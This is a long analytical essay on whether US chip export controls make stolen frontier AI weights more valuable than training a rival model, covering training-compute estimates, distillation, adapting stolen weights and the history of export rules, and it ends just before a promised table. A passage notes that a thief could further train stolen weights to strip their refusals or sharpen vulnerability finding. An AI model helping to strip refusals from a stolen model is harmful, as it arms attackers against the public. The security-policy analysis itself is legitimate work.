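# Do chip export controls make stealing frontier AI weights worth more than training a rival model?

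## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with the code and chips to run them, can use the model. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, and security researchers urge them to protect the files from foreign intelligence services, especially China's. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted China's supply of the specialised chips used to train such models. These export controls and the campaign for better security at AI companies developed separately. The argument connecting them is that the chip controls make American weights more worth stealing, because they make it harder for China to train its own models.

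The argument answers the objection that protecting a frontier model's weights isn't worthwhile. Defending them against a determined state is very expensive and slows down the researchers who use them. Critics say that if a Chinese company will soon train an equally good model anyway, even a perfect defence helps only until then, which may not be long. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The article describes the main disagreement in the field as how fast China is catching up, not whether it is.

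Defenders of the argument reply that catching up takes chips, which the controls keep scarce, while a thief takes the finished product and skips the wait. Some people in the field plainly think such theft worth preventing. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the tasks of AI security, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first for importance. (Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services.)

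### Weights, training and computing power

A large language model combines an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, with weights, which are a very large set of numbers set by training. The developer starts with random weights, runs text through the model, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment (a "token") with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, thousands of chips repeat this process over trillions of tokens for weeks or months. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

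Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the operator uses computing power, or "compute", only to read each request and produce each answer. The developer therefore needs the compute for training before the model is of any use, while the compute needed for inference grows with the amount of work the model does.

Analysts measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that of GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much.

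Because chips differ in speed, a stock of them is usually measured in a different unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is an amount of chips whose peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work, equals that of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022. That speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The number of H100e a training run needs depends on its total FLOP and how long it lasts. *AI 2027* estimates in a footnote that the data centres of its fictional American company could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 150 days. That is about 13 million seconds, so the run needs about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or nearly 400,000 H100e working continuously at peak speed. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a real run of that size would need considerably more. The unit also leaves out how much memory the chips have and how fast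 they exchange data, so two stocks with the same H100e count may not be equally good for training.

Training produces a file whose size depends on how many weights the model has, not on how much computation went into choosing them. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, whether training took a week or a year. The file can be copied like any other, and the copy performs exactly as the original does. However, RAND, the American research organisation, observed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that files of several terabytes are easier to monitor, and their theft easier to prevent, than smaller secrets.

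The same report contains the clearest statement of what a thief gains. To reproduce a model's weights, a rival needs the training compute, the data and the developer's improvements in method. To use a stolen copy, it needs only the architecture and enough compute for inference. The report describes the architecture as hard to protect, since many employees must know it, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. On compute, it contrasts the thousands of chip-years reportedly used to train GPT-4 with an inference cost of less than a cent per thousand tokens. It concludes that once an attacker has the weights, abuse of the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

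### The premises

Written out in full, the argument that chip controls make weights more worth stealing has five premises.

1. US export controls limit how large a model, and so how capable a model, Chinese developers can train.
2. Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and more efficient algorithms do not remove that limit.
3. Stolen weights spare the thief the training.
4. The thief has enough chips to put the stolen model to use.
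5. No easier route, such as training on the American model's outputs or downloading a free model, gives the same capability as soon.

If all five hold, theft brings a capability forward by some number of months, and the controls make that number larger. A little notation shows how the premises depend on one another. Let *T* stand for the date at which China has a given capability in working order: *T*(theft) if it steals the weights, *T*(training) if it trains its own model without them, *T*(copying) if it trains on the outputs of the American model, and *T*(download) if it waits for somebody to publish an equally good one. Then

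time saved by theft = min[ *T*(training), *T*(copying), *T*(download) ] − *T*(theft).

Export controls make theft more valuable only if they delay the fastest alternative, lawful or unlawful, because that is what the thief would otherwise use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China could match a new American model in fourteen months by training its own, in seven by copying the American model's outputs, and in one by stealing the weights, and that no equally good model is free to download in that time. Theft saves six months. If tighter controls stretch the fourteen months to twenty, theft still saves six, because copying was already faster than training.

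Export controls can also reduce the time saved by stealing a model, because they can delay its use. A country with too few chips to train a large model may also have too few to run one for many users, or to run the thousands of simultaneous copies that make a model useful in research. If that shortage delays useful work with the stolen model from the first month to the fourth, the saving in the example drops from six months to three. The claim that China lacks chips for training is therefore in tension with the claim that it has enough for inference. Both can be true, since training a model is a very different scale of task from running it in moderate numbers, but anyone who makes the argument has to show that China's supply falls between the two requirements.

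Kyle Chan, testifying to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, attributed Chinese companies' lack of computing scale only partly to American export controls. He also cited weak and scarce domestic chips and much more limited access to capital. Stealing weights would save a company with little capital the cost of training, even if Nvidia could sell to it freely. Evidence that theft is valuable therefore may not show that the controls make it more valuable.

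The premises address the value of theft but not its likelihood, and nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. They also give no reason to think that saving a few months matters. The critic who says that delay "buys little" may accept every premise and still doubt that six months make a difference.

### Who has made it

Few writers state the whole argument. The part about weights is older and more widely held. Its best-known version is in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that a model is "just a large file of numbers on a server" and that an adversary who steals it immediately matches trillions of dollars of investment. He also answered the objection that a lead of a few months matters little. He expected AI systems to do AI research themselves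 before long, which would sharply accelerate progress. A lead of one or two years would then leave time to make the technology safe, but a lead of one or two months would not.

Yet Aschenbrenner's views only partly support the argument about chips. He thought that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would have done little for China, and that weights would become very valuable only when models could automate research. He thought the theft of algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques that let a developer get more from the same hardware, mattered more than the chip controls. He guessed that the controls raised Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold, while the secrets could be worth ten or a hundred times more compute. He also feared the theft of weights partly because he expected China to build data centres faster than the United States. With that much compute, China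 could plausibly put a stolen model to use, but a shortage of chips would be an unlikely reason for stealing it.

*AI 2027* explicitly links the theft of model weights to the chip shortage. Export controls and weak government support leave China with about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and its leading company, called DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader. Weaker models then slow China's own research, so the gap could widen. Chinese leaders expect only one chance to steal an American model, so they weigh taking the current one against waiting for a better one. They wait, and steal the better one in February 2027. The scenario estimates that even the earlier model would have sped up China's AI research by nearly 50%. The theft mainly helps China reach the next model faster, though DeepCent must first work out how to run the stolen one efficiently on the chips it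 has. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, follows the same pattern. DeepCent lags by more than six months, the state steals the weights, and the company adapts them for release under its own name. Both scenarios are careful guesses by professional forecasters, which show that the argument is coherent but are not evidence that its premises are true.

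The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* comes closest to making the full argument as policy advice. It credits the controls with helping the United States keep or widen its lead, and warns that theft could undo this. Chinese developers could steal an American company's unreleased model, use it to train smaller, cheaper ones (a technique called distillation), and so "bypass U.S. semiconductor export controls". Distillation matters here because it affects whether a thief short of chips could use the stolen model. The focus on unreleased models also matters, because outsiders have no access to those models' outputs and so cannot copy them.

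The newsletter ChinaTalk discussed the question in November 2026, days after the Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. Its analysts expected the rule to cut China's supply of compute substantially if officials enforced it, and asked whether Chinese efforts to steal weights and methods would intensify. They wrote that the need for good security at American companies "has only increased". They listed the potential for stolen weights among the reasons the gap in capability is probably narrower than the gap in compute. But they added that deploying a stolen model at scale also takes chips, and that the rule's threshold, equal to roughly 760 H100s, is low enough to catch large inference clusters.

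The US government has covered chips and model weights in a single policy at least once. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule since withdrawn, was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. It revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of certain unpublished models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also pairs the two, but its nonproliferation plan aims to keep chips and weights from terrorists and other rogue actors and does not depend on China's shortage of chips.

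### Who doubts it

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the controls had already failed. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen granted that claim some merit but rejected the inference that leading AI no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, questions the usual focus on China's national chip deficit, which may not be decisive if China can concentrate enough chips in one effort. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts how much a thief short of chips could do with a model that is expensive to run.

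Others accept that chips hold China back but point to ways around the limit other than stealing weights. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls algorithmic improvements "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", which supports the claim that efficiency does not remove the limit set by chips. But the company, which competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, says they keep up by using smuggled and rented chips and by copying American models' outputs on a mass scale (distillation). Its explanation does not mention stolen weights. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers and covers AI risk, likewise holds that distillation is much of the reason China is less far behind than its chips alone would put it. If they are right, the argument's weakest premise is that China has no easier way to catch up than stealing weights.

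Lohn's *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), testimony to a congressional commission, described Chinese incentives to steal American AI as "mixed". Chinese companies compete to spread cheap models that are good enough for most purposes, and the authorities distrust foreign systems and would accept shortages to build up a domestic chip industry. He thought this was changing, because Anthropic had just withheld its model Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, from general release, and a state that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it.

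In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry effort to protect AI companies against states, explicitly raised the critics' question of why any of this matters if China is catching up. Her answer did not mention chips. She argued that when two rivals are evenly matched and AI systems have begun to do the research, each has a strong reason to sabotage the other, and that a developer that cannot keep intruders away from its weights also cannot stop them from damaging its models.

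## What does a thief save by taking weights instead of training a model?

The third premise, that stolen weights spare the thief the training, is the easiest to accept. The value of skipping a training run depends on how many chips the thief would otherwise have had for it. The same run could take one company a few weeks and another several years.

### How long a training run takes

Four quantities determine the length of a run:

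*T* = *C* / (*N* × *p* × *u*)

*C* is the total FLOP the run requires, *N* is the number of chips, *p* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *u* is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. *T* here is a duration in seconds, not a date like *T*(theft).

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic (*p*) is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes a utilisation (*u*) of 0.4. At those values, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and would finish the run in 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. With 10,000 H100s, it would take about four years.

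The H100-equivalent is based on 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, so a developer who trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would halve both training times.

Utilisation is harder to estimate than peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35% for the main training of Chinese models. They chose this low range because of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under the first export rules. It has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse memory and slower links between chips. At those rates, 100,000 chips would need 165 to 386 days for a run of Grok 4's size. Export controls can therefore lengthen training by lowering *u* as well as *N*.

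A separate estimate from Epoch AI gives a rough check on the 145-day figure. It puts Grok 4's training at 246 million H100-hours, or about 100 days on 100,000 chips, and its cost at $490 million. Combined with the FLOP estimate, that implies a utilisation of 56%, well above the other assumptions. Both estimates rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, so the 145 days should be read as somewhere between three months and a year.

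The four-year figure is probably too high, because a sensible company would wait for training to get cheaper before starting. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of fixed capability falls about fourfold each year, through better algorithms and cheaper hardware. If a company with 10,000 chips got that whole improvement and waited *w* years before starting, it would finish after *w* + 4/4^*w* years. It would finish soonest by waiting about fifteen months and then training for about nine, a total of two years. Export controls cut the company off from some of the hardware improvement, so the total would probably fall between two and four years.

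OpenAI is at the other extreme. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, split about evenly between research and development and serving customers. If the research half could work as a single cluster at 40% utilisation, it would finish a run of Grok 4's size in about seventeen days. That is optimistic, since the chips are in different places. Still, a company with so many chips would gain little time by stealing such a model, while a company with 10,000 would gain years. The argument about export controls relies on Chinese developers being closer to the company with 10,000.

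### How large the runs are

Developers of closed models rarely publish *C*, so outsiders estimate it from what they know of the chips and the length of the run, or infer it from the model's test scores. Developers of open-weight models often publish enough to calculate it with a standard approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A parameter here means a weight. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Only "active" parameters count because most large models now use mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through a small part of the network. DeepSeek's largest V4 model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, but only 49 billion are active for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations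 per active weight per token, that is about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same calculation works for two other Chinese models. *GLM-5* (2026), by Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and Tsinghua University, reports 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), by Moonshot AI, reports 32 billion and 15.5 trillion. Epoch AI estimated the American figures in the table, except the one for Grok 4, which comes from its summary of findings. The last column uses the training-time formula with the same assumptions as before.

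| Model | Training FLOP | Basis | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (US) | 5 × 10²⁶ | xAI's public statements | 4 years |
| Grok-3 (US) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Estimate rated high-precision | 3.6 years |
| Claude Opus 4 (US) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Estimate rated speculative | 14 months |
| GPT-4 (US) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and training time | 2 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (China) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Parameters and tokens | 4 weeks |
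| GLM-5 (China) | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Parameters and tokens | 3 weeks |
| Kimi K2 (China) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Parameters and tokens | 9 days |

The American figures can be badly wrong. Epoch AI estimated from test scores that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. On models whose true figure is known, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch separately estimated that the training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that hardware would have performed between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is two to nine times the first estimate.

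*Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot AI's much larger 2026 model of the same name has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. The size of its training run is unknown without a token count. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as GPT-4's. The GLM-5 figure also excludes successors such as GLM-5.1.

No one has published an estimate of this kind for the closed frontier models of 2026, which a thief would most want. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a model trained a year after Grok 4 would take 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or two years on 100,000 H100s. But the trend doesn't reliably predict the compute used for any one model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

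The size of the American run is a poor measure of what a thief saves. Grok 4's run was about fifty times the size of V4-Pro's, yet *DeepSeek-V4* claims that its model trails the best American ones in reasoning by three to six months, though this is the company's own assessment and may be generous. A Chinese company that wanted Grok 4's abilities would look for the cheapest way to get them, using newer methods and whatever it could learn from others, rather than repeat xAI's run. Theft saves it the cost of that cheaper route.

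### Experiments, reinforcement learning and failed runs

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI used press reports of documents shown to investors to estimate how OpenAI's 2024 compute spending was divided. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research figure being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed a two-year spread and so counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs for OpenAI's released models, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora, cost about $500 million. The other nine-tenths went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The totals are approximate because the investor documents dated from September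 2024 and were partly based on forecasts.

Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's. The budgets differed far more than these percentages, with MiniMax at $141 million over a year and Z.ai at $216 million, against OpenAI's $5 billion. MiniMax's percentage is uncertain because about 40% of its final-run compute comes from a rough estimate for one video model. Without that family of models, the percentage falls to about 12%.

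In an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that companies do all this experimenting because they want to know their method is right before they commit to a long and costly run. A mistake found halfway through can waste months of a large cluster's time. Some of the experimental budget also goes on failed jobs, debugging and idle chips between tests.

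A thief also saves research, but only the part it would have had to do itself. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cite data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on research compute since 2024, and describe the resulting knowledge as the recipe that rivals are trying to copy. But Denain and Wu point out that a follower doesn't need to repeat the search that produced the recipe, because it can read publications, hear rumours, study how the leading models behave, train on their outputs, or be encouraged by knowing that something is possible. Followers would therefore be expected to spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle it.

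The Chinese shares still give a rough multiplier. If final runs account for between an eighth and a little under a quarter of research spending, then developing a model costs a follower about four to eight times as much as the final run alone. Most of this spending is rent for chips, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the ratio applies better to chip-time than to FLOP. A run like V4-Pro's would take four weeks on 10,000 H100s, and the whole project might occupy the same chips for four to eight months. DeepSeek may well work differently from MiniMax and Z.ai, and the ratio covers a company's whole output for a year rather than a single model. Even so, it suggests that counting only the final run understates the saving several times over.

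Reinforcement learning adds costs that the standard approximation leaves out. In this stage, the model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a program or solving a maths problem, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. GLM-5 went through three such stages in a row, for reasoning, for working as an agent and for general behaviour. DeepSeek trained a separate model for each field, including mathematics and coding, and then merged them into one.

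A thief who takes the finished model also skips reinforcement learning, which uses chips poorly because the model spends most of the time writing out its attempts one token at a time. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20% in their main text, and less in their appendix. Suppose a company adds a reinforcement learning stage that needs a tenth of the FLOP of Grok 4's run and achieves 10% utilisation. On 100,000 H100s, that stage adds 58 days to the original 145, which is 40% more time for 10% more operations.

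### What the weights leave out

Open-weight models show what someone can do with a model they did not train. A person who downloads one is in much the same position as a thief, except that the developer usually supplies working code and instructions. Moonshot published K3's weights, code and some of its training software. It described how it collected its training data but did not release the data, so, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes, nobody could reproduce the model from scratch with what was published. A thief might get less, depending on what else was on the server.

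Training data can matter a great deal. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a new, smaller base model performed as well as V4-Pro's in DeepSeek's own tests while activating far fewer parameters, and partly credits improvements in how the company selects and prepares its training text. A thief with V4-Pro's weights would have had an equally good model, but not the data preparation methods that helped make the smaller one possible. A model will sometimes repeat passages it has memorised, but nobody can fully recover the training data or the filtering methods from the weights.

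Whether a thief also gets the training method is less clear-cut, because some of it is visible in the model itself. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3's "scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times that of K2, meaning roughly that Moonshot gets more capability from the same training compute. Part of this gain may come from the architecture, which a thief would probably get too. But a thief couldn't recover from the weights the training settings, the order of the data or the many failed experiments. This matters because a good method improves every later model, and the stolen weights are only one model as it was when copied.

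A stolen model loses value quickly. Ord values stolen weights at what the thief would otherwise spend to train an equivalent model, and that cost falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, weights that would cost $490 million to replace today would cost about $120 million to replace in a year and $30 million in two. Ord was discussing a case in which training runs had stopped growing at about the size of GPT-4's, but at least one company's, xAI's, grew to more than twenty times that size. Larger runs make each new set of weights more valuable when it appears, but they don't slow the decline of the old ones. To stay level with the American company, the thief would have to steal again or learn to build the next model itself.

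### What a thief can build on them

Weights can also be trained further. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the weights in DeepSeek's V4 models on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. The firm Applied Compute has run reinforcement learning on K3. It found that using a compressed version of the model to generate attempts at tasks did not noticeably increase the mismatch with the full-precision version it was training. Neither group needed to repeat the original training run, so a thief could presumably adapt a stolen American model in the same way, perhaps to remove its refusals or make it better at finding software flaws.

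Someone who holds a model's weights can make some quite deep changes to it with little further training. GLM-5's developers replaced the model's attention mechanism, which determines which earlier words matter to the next one, with a more efficient design. *GLM-5* reports that, after a short warm-up, 20 billion tokens of training were enough to match the original on the developers' tests. That is less than a thousandth of the tokens the model had already been trained on. A thief could use the same method to make a stolen model cheaper to run, though probably not as easily, because GLM-5's developers used data and settings from their own recent training and a thief would have to find substitutes.

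Weights can even help start a larger model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Solar Open 2, a model built with Korean in mind, began with selected weights transferred from its predecessor. Its developers kept the main structure and raised the number of experts from 128 to 320. They had designed the earlier model themselves and already used its tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens).

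Other improvements take almost as much compute as training the original model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training the K2 base model on another 15 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the 15.5 trillion it began with. At 32 billion active parameters, the additional training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 3.0 × 10²⁴ for the original run. Someone who stole K2 to make K2.5 would have saved about half the total compute.

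The stolen model can also serve as a teacher. When DeepSeek merged its specialists, the student model wrote its own answers and learned to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to those of the teachers. For a single position in the text, the student tries to reduce

Σ *s*(*v*) log[ *s*(*v*) / *t*(*v*) ],

where *v* runs over every token in the vocabulary, *s*(*v*) is the probability the student gives that token and *t*(*v*) the probability the teacher gives it. The sum is zero when they agree exactly. Calculating it requires the teacher's probability for every possible token, often more than 100,000 of them, at every step. Someone who holds the weights can compute all of these. A customer who pays for access normally sees only the chosen words, and often just a summary of the model's reasoning, since developers hide the rest to stop competitors from training on it.

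This advantage has limits. The comparison works directly only if both models divide text into the same tokens, and the thief needs compute to run the teacher as well as to train the student. Wildeford and Bearman, who regard training on another model's outputs as a serious threat, concede that the amount of ability it transfers is "unclear and disputed" and that adding such outputs to one's own training doesn't always help. They are writing about copying through paid access. Full probabilities should train a student better than text alone, but no public experiment has tested this with a stolen frontier model.

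Stealing weights saves all the training compute if the thief uses the model as it is, because the developer has already done the final run, the reinforcement learning and the experiments behind them. Adapting the model takes extra training, which may require less than a thousandth of the original compute or nearly as much again. A thief who wants to build the next generation must still do the whole final run, unless the stolen weights can seed the new model. The stolen model helps mainly as a better teacher and research assistant. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on using stolen weights to build the next generation, and its fictional Chinese company still needs huge numbers of chips after the theft.

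### What the saving is worth

The time saved by theft, the gap between having a capability through stolen weights and having it by the fastest other route, doesn't by itself measure value. A country that can run ten copies of a model for a year has gained less than one that can run a million. A rough expression is

value of theft ≈ (months saved × use per month that available chips allow) + compute freed for other work.

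The two terms have different units and can't be added, so this is only a way to keep track of the argument. "Use" means whatever the thief wants from the model, such as finding software flaws, doing AI research or serving customers, and these need vastly different amounts of computing. If chips freed from training are used to run the stolen model, they count only in the first term.

The amount of compute that theft frees depends on the training run the thief would otherwise have needed. If that run were the size of Grok 4's, theft would free about 350 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, worth about $700 million at $2 an hour and enough for about fifty runs like V4-Pro's. If a run like V4-Pro's could have reached the same capability, theft would free about 7 million H100-hours, or perhaps 30 to 55 million including experiments. The lower figures are more realistic for a company that is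 good at reproducing other developers' advances.

The five premises affect different parts of the expression.

| Premise | What it affects |
|---|---|
| 1. Controls limit Chinese training | The date of *T*(training), and how much each freed chip-hour is worth |
| 2. Workarounds don't remove the limit | The same two: smuggled and rented chips raise *N*, and better algorithms lower *C* |
| 3. Stolen weights spare the training | The compute freed, and how soon *T*(theft) can come |
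| 4. The thief can use the model | Use per month, and *T*(theft) if a lack of chips delays the first useful work |
| 5. No easier route exists | *T*(copying) and *T*(download), which set an upper limit on the months saved |

Controls can thus make theft more valuable beyond the months it saves. A company that cannot buy more chips should value an hour on the ones it has more highly than a company that can, so it gains more from avoiding a long training run. This holds even when copying another model's outputs would be quicker than training alone, although theft then frees only the chips that copying would have used.

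The same shortage also reduces how much a thief can use the model each month. If tighter controls doubled the months saved from six to twelve but halved the number of copies the thief could run, the first term would not change.

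## Which chips, computing services and models do US rules keep from China?

How much a thief saves by stealing weights depends partly on what Chinese companies can get lawfully, and the United States has changed its export rules almost every year since 2022. Most of these rules don't ban sales but require the seller to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS will almost always refuse a licence under a "presumption of denial", but may grant one under "case-by-case review".

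### Chips, memory and tools, 2022 to 2024

BIS announced its first broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, along with limits on the equipment for making them. Mondaq's legal summary *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) describes them as an attempt to keep China out of leading-edge chipmaking while leaving older chips alone. A chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure of speed that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

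TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. The rule covered a chip only if it reached both the TPP limit and the limit on the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing those links, as it did with the H800.

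The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales by dropping the test on links and requiring a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covered some slower chips based on their performance density, roughly TPP divided by the chip's area, so that buyers couldn't get around the limit with many small chips. To stop resale through third countries, it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

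Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of only 2,368 but more and faster memory than the H100. That made it weak for training but fairly good for inference, because much of the time spent generating text one token at a time goes to reading weights from memory. The H20 would therefore have been more useful to someone who stole a model's weights than to a company training a model from scratch.

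In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeted the parts and tools that China needs to make its own AI chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. The threshold was a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of memory. The restriction applied only to memory sold separately, so the H20, which came with its memory attached, stayed legal.

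In the same package, BIS claimed authority over foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chip and told exporters to presume that every foreign tool contains one, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. BIS also added 140 names to the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

### The short-lived control on model weights

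The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, would have extended licensing to the whole world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could have bought chips without limit, while license applications for China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have faced a presumption of denial. Every other country would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

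The rule controlled the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more under a new export category, ECCN 4E091, but exempted published weights, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would have met that threshold, while GPT-4 would not. Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied, with a presumption of denial outside a list of close allies. The control could also apply to a model trained abroad if the data centre relied on controlled chips.

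According to Wiley Rein, the stated goal of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* is to keep advanced models "out of the hands of malicious actors" while letting trustworthy countries have both the models and the chips to train them. Under the rule, a cloud company renting out computing power to help train a 4E091-sized model for a company from certain countries is a "red flag", meaning a sign of a possible violation.

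BIS officially stated part of the argument when it treated finished weights and the chips to train them as two ways to get the same capability, and saw little point in blocking only one. But blocking both makes sense even if neither affects the value of the other. BIS did not claim, in its stated goal or in the red flag, that a shortage of chips gives China more reason to steal.

A licence requirement is also a weak defence against theft, because thieves would ignore it. The control could have helped indirectly by discouraging companies from keeping copies of their weights in poorly protected data centres abroad. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that the rule attached security conditions to its scheme for approving data-centre operators.

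Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. For the time being, BIS replaced the rule with two warnings. It warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking American law, and that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms could be a sign of military use. Neither warning set a threshold, and the older restrictions on selling chips to China stayed in force.

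BIS finally deleted the Diffusion rule in November 2026, with the same rule that restricted overseas chip rental and did most to limit China's remote access to chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists 4E091, which carried the only general licence requirement for closed weights, among the provisions removed.

The government can still require a licence by writing to a company. In June 2026 it used such letters for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Each letter binds only the company that receives it, so it can't replace a general rule.

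### The H20 and the H200

The government used the same method on the H20, which was then the main AI chip that could legally be sold to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with comparable memory or link speeds. In July it reversed itself, and Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The government published no new threshold for either the ban or the reversal.

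A more lasting change came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some much faster chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory, qualifies, but the newer Blackwell generation does not.

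The table uses performance figures from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Its last column shows how many chips it takes to exceed the overseas rental limit introduced in November 2026.

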